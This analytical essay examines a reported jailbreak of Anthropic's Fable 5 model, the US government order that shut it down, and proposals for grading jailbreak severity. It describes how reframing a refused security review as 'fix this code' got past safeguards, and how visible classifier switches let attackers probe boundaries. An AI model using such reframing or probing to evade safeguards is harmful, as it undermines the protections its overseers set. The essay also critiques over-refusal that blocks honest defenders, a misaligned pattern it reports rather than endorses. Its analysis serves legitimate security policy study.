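SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that, shortly after the launch, Pliny the Liberator used several AI agents to write prompts and claimed to have obtained useful information on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that Pliny had bypassed only the model's refusals, not its classifiers. It added that some of the published answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information available in public sources. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) disagreed in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, writing that users had needed only days to bypass the restriction on cyberattacks.

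Meanwhile, the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to CNAS, officials heard that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model too, and acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

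At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. It ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who had a script querying Fable 5 every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm. Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported the shutdown the same day, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed the letter. CNAS calls this the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

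On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) also gives the last two dates.

Before the return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. That figure applies to the technique as reported, so it is a result against a static attack. Anthropic says government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

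### Was "fix this code" a jailbreak?

Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and says Anthropic did not pay her. In the post that Willison quotes, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with deliberately planted ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris told *The Atlantic* that this was "the model working as intended".

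The government has given much less detail. Its letter did not specify the security concern, and CNAS reports only that the administration attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". In remarks published by CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner questioned the administration's motive because it had been openly hostile to Anthropic. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic and an expert it consulted, though officials may have had stronger evidence that they did not publish.

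Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that had revealed a few minor, previously known flaws. The company's fuller account on 30 June also mentioned the exploit. By then, Anthropic had tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit.

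By the definition used here, the technique was a jailbreak, because Anthropic had set the system to refuse a security review and a differently worded request obtained much of what the review would have revealed. It misdirected the system by changing the task. Moussouris's objection is really to the refusal of the first request. She could be right that the system should not have refused it, even though the second request got past a safeguard.

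The two requests are hard to separate because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Testing the repair often means attempting the attack it should stop, and the same script demonstrates the attack when run against an unrepaired copy. The maintainer of a program and a criminal who has downloaded its code may therefore send identical prompts and want identical answers. The detective-novel assistant would face the same difficulty if someone pasted in the last chapter and asked it to correct any inconsistencies, because the corrections an editor needs may also reveal the murderer.

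After the redeployment, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
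| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow |

A request to find the flaws in a program could belong to the second category or the third, depending on how well hidden the flaws are. A classifier that processes only the prompt may be unable to distinguish the two, because nobody knows what the flaws are until the model has analysed the program. Classifying such a request properly requires reading the answer and estimating whether a weaker model could have produced it.

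This also limits what Anthropic's comparison can prove. It is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker little that was new. But Fable 5 has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind its classifiers, and the comparison doesn't show how it would have responded to the same wording when given code whose flaws only a model with those abilities can find. If the classifiers would have blocked the response, the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic maintains; if not, the government had reason to worry, even though the examples in the report were harmless. Testing the technique on such code with the original classifiers would settle the question, but Anthropic's account of 30 June describes no such test.

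The episode also can't show how well the monitoring worked. Anthropic reviewed recent usage after Pliny's claim and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous material, but the model had been public for only three days when the directive arrived. This single case shows that an ordinary-sounding request can get past an expensive set of classifiers, but not how often this happens or whether another company's system would have handled the same request better.

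### The safety margin and its cost

Fable 5 refused the security review because it has an unusually wide safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic's classifiers block as a precaution. Because of this margin, a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches harmless material. Anthropic judged every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be of this kind.

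The classifiers mostly affect honest users. At launch, they sent a request to Opus 4.8 in just under 5% of sessions. If one session in 10,000 were malicious and the classifiers caught it, a 5% rate would mean 500 flagged sessions, 499 of them innocent. The real share of malicious sessions is unknown, but it would have to be far higher than that before most flagged users were attackers. The classifier added in July also flags harmless coding and debugging more often than before. Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders while real vulnerabilities go unfixed.

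A wide margin also increases the number of jailbreaks people can report. The more harmless material a system blocks, the more often a reworded request will get something the system was set to refuse. With a narrower margin, Fable 5 might have done the security review when first asked, and Amazon's researchers would have had no refusal to get around.

How wide the margin needs to be depends partly on what attackers can observe. Fable 5's fourth new safeguard, against helping others to build leading AI models, at first altered some answers without notifying the user. Within 48 hours of an angry public reaction, Anthropic replaced this with a visible switch to Opus. The LessWrong review supports the change but notes that attackers can use the visible switch to learn which wordings the classifier catches, so Anthropic has to block a wider range of requests to compensate. Boundary Point Jailbreaking,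 the UK institute's automated method, refines an attack using only the system's outward responses, which include this kind of signal.

Anthropic at first set the margin in biology wide enough to block almost the whole subject, because refining the classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that legitimate and dangerous work can involve the same steps. For example, researchers developing a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from studies of toxic snake venom.

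Anthropic replaced that classifier on 7 August. Staff had rewritten the rules with advice from experts, described the permitted uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests went to a weaker model about 85% less often. Users can now ask about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic attributes the drop to the new classifier being better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and says it still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. Publishing the miss rates of both versions would show how much of the drop came from missing more of those requests.

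Anthropic has also changed its rules for cybersecurity. Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that anyone may ask it to find vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, a technique that attackers use more. The rules for Opus 5 therefore permit the request that Fable 5 refused in Amazon's test, and this is close to what Moussouris had argued for. However, Opus 5 is much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting the flaws it finds, so the same rule might be riskier on a stronger model. Anthropic widened the cybersecurity margin again for Fable 5.1, although *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports fewer false refusals than Fable 5 had at launch.

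Anthropic now also relies more on knowing who the user is. The product page for *Claude Fable 5.2* invites security teams and life scientists to apply for verification and less restrictive safeguards. Verification supplies some of the evidence that was missing from the request "fix this code", although a verified researcher can still misuse the model.

### Grading a jailbreak by its consequences

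In June, companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and CNAS has proposed its own criteria. Each has four axes, but the two sets overlap only partly.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain, compared with existing tools | Unlocks, or how dangerous the material is |
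| How many requests it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work it takes to turn into an attack | Ease of weaponisation | – |
| Whether it works in one reply, a conversation or a long agentic task | – | Depth |

Anthropic adds up a jailbreak's scores on the scale's axes to give a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times as serious as the one before. Reviewers may raise the result but not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is at level 0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been serious, but one that revealed it today would score zero because every scanner detects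 it.

An attack success rate contains none of this information. A technique that makes a model find Log4Shell every time has a success rate of 100% and a severity of zero. Another technique might work only 1% of the time but reveal an unknown flaw in software that hospitals use, and Anthropic's rules would let reviewers raise its level because of that one result. Likewise, the roughly 5% success rate of automated tree search against Fable 5 doesn't measure how much harm the successful answers could do.

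The Amazon report led to the shutdown, although on Anthropic's evidence the Amazon technique would probably score zero, since weaker models could do the same work. The UK institute's method looks more serious on CNAS's depth axis, because it worked on long agentic tasks, but less serious on diffusion, because developing it took a specialist team.

There are two reasons for caution about Anthropic's scale. The company drafted it during a dispute in which its main defence was that other models could do the same, and the scale makes that comparison decisive. Also, as widely available models improve, more dangerous abilities will count as nothing new, even if the total risk to the public has grown. Availability elsewhere is also a factor in CNAS's "unlocks" axis, but it doesn't end the assessment.

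Who scores a jailbreak also matters. CNAS wants the government's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency to run a permanent review process. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and score it before choosing a response, which could range from a repair to the withdrawal of the model. In June, the withdrawal came first, and Anthropic, Amazon and the government spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence.
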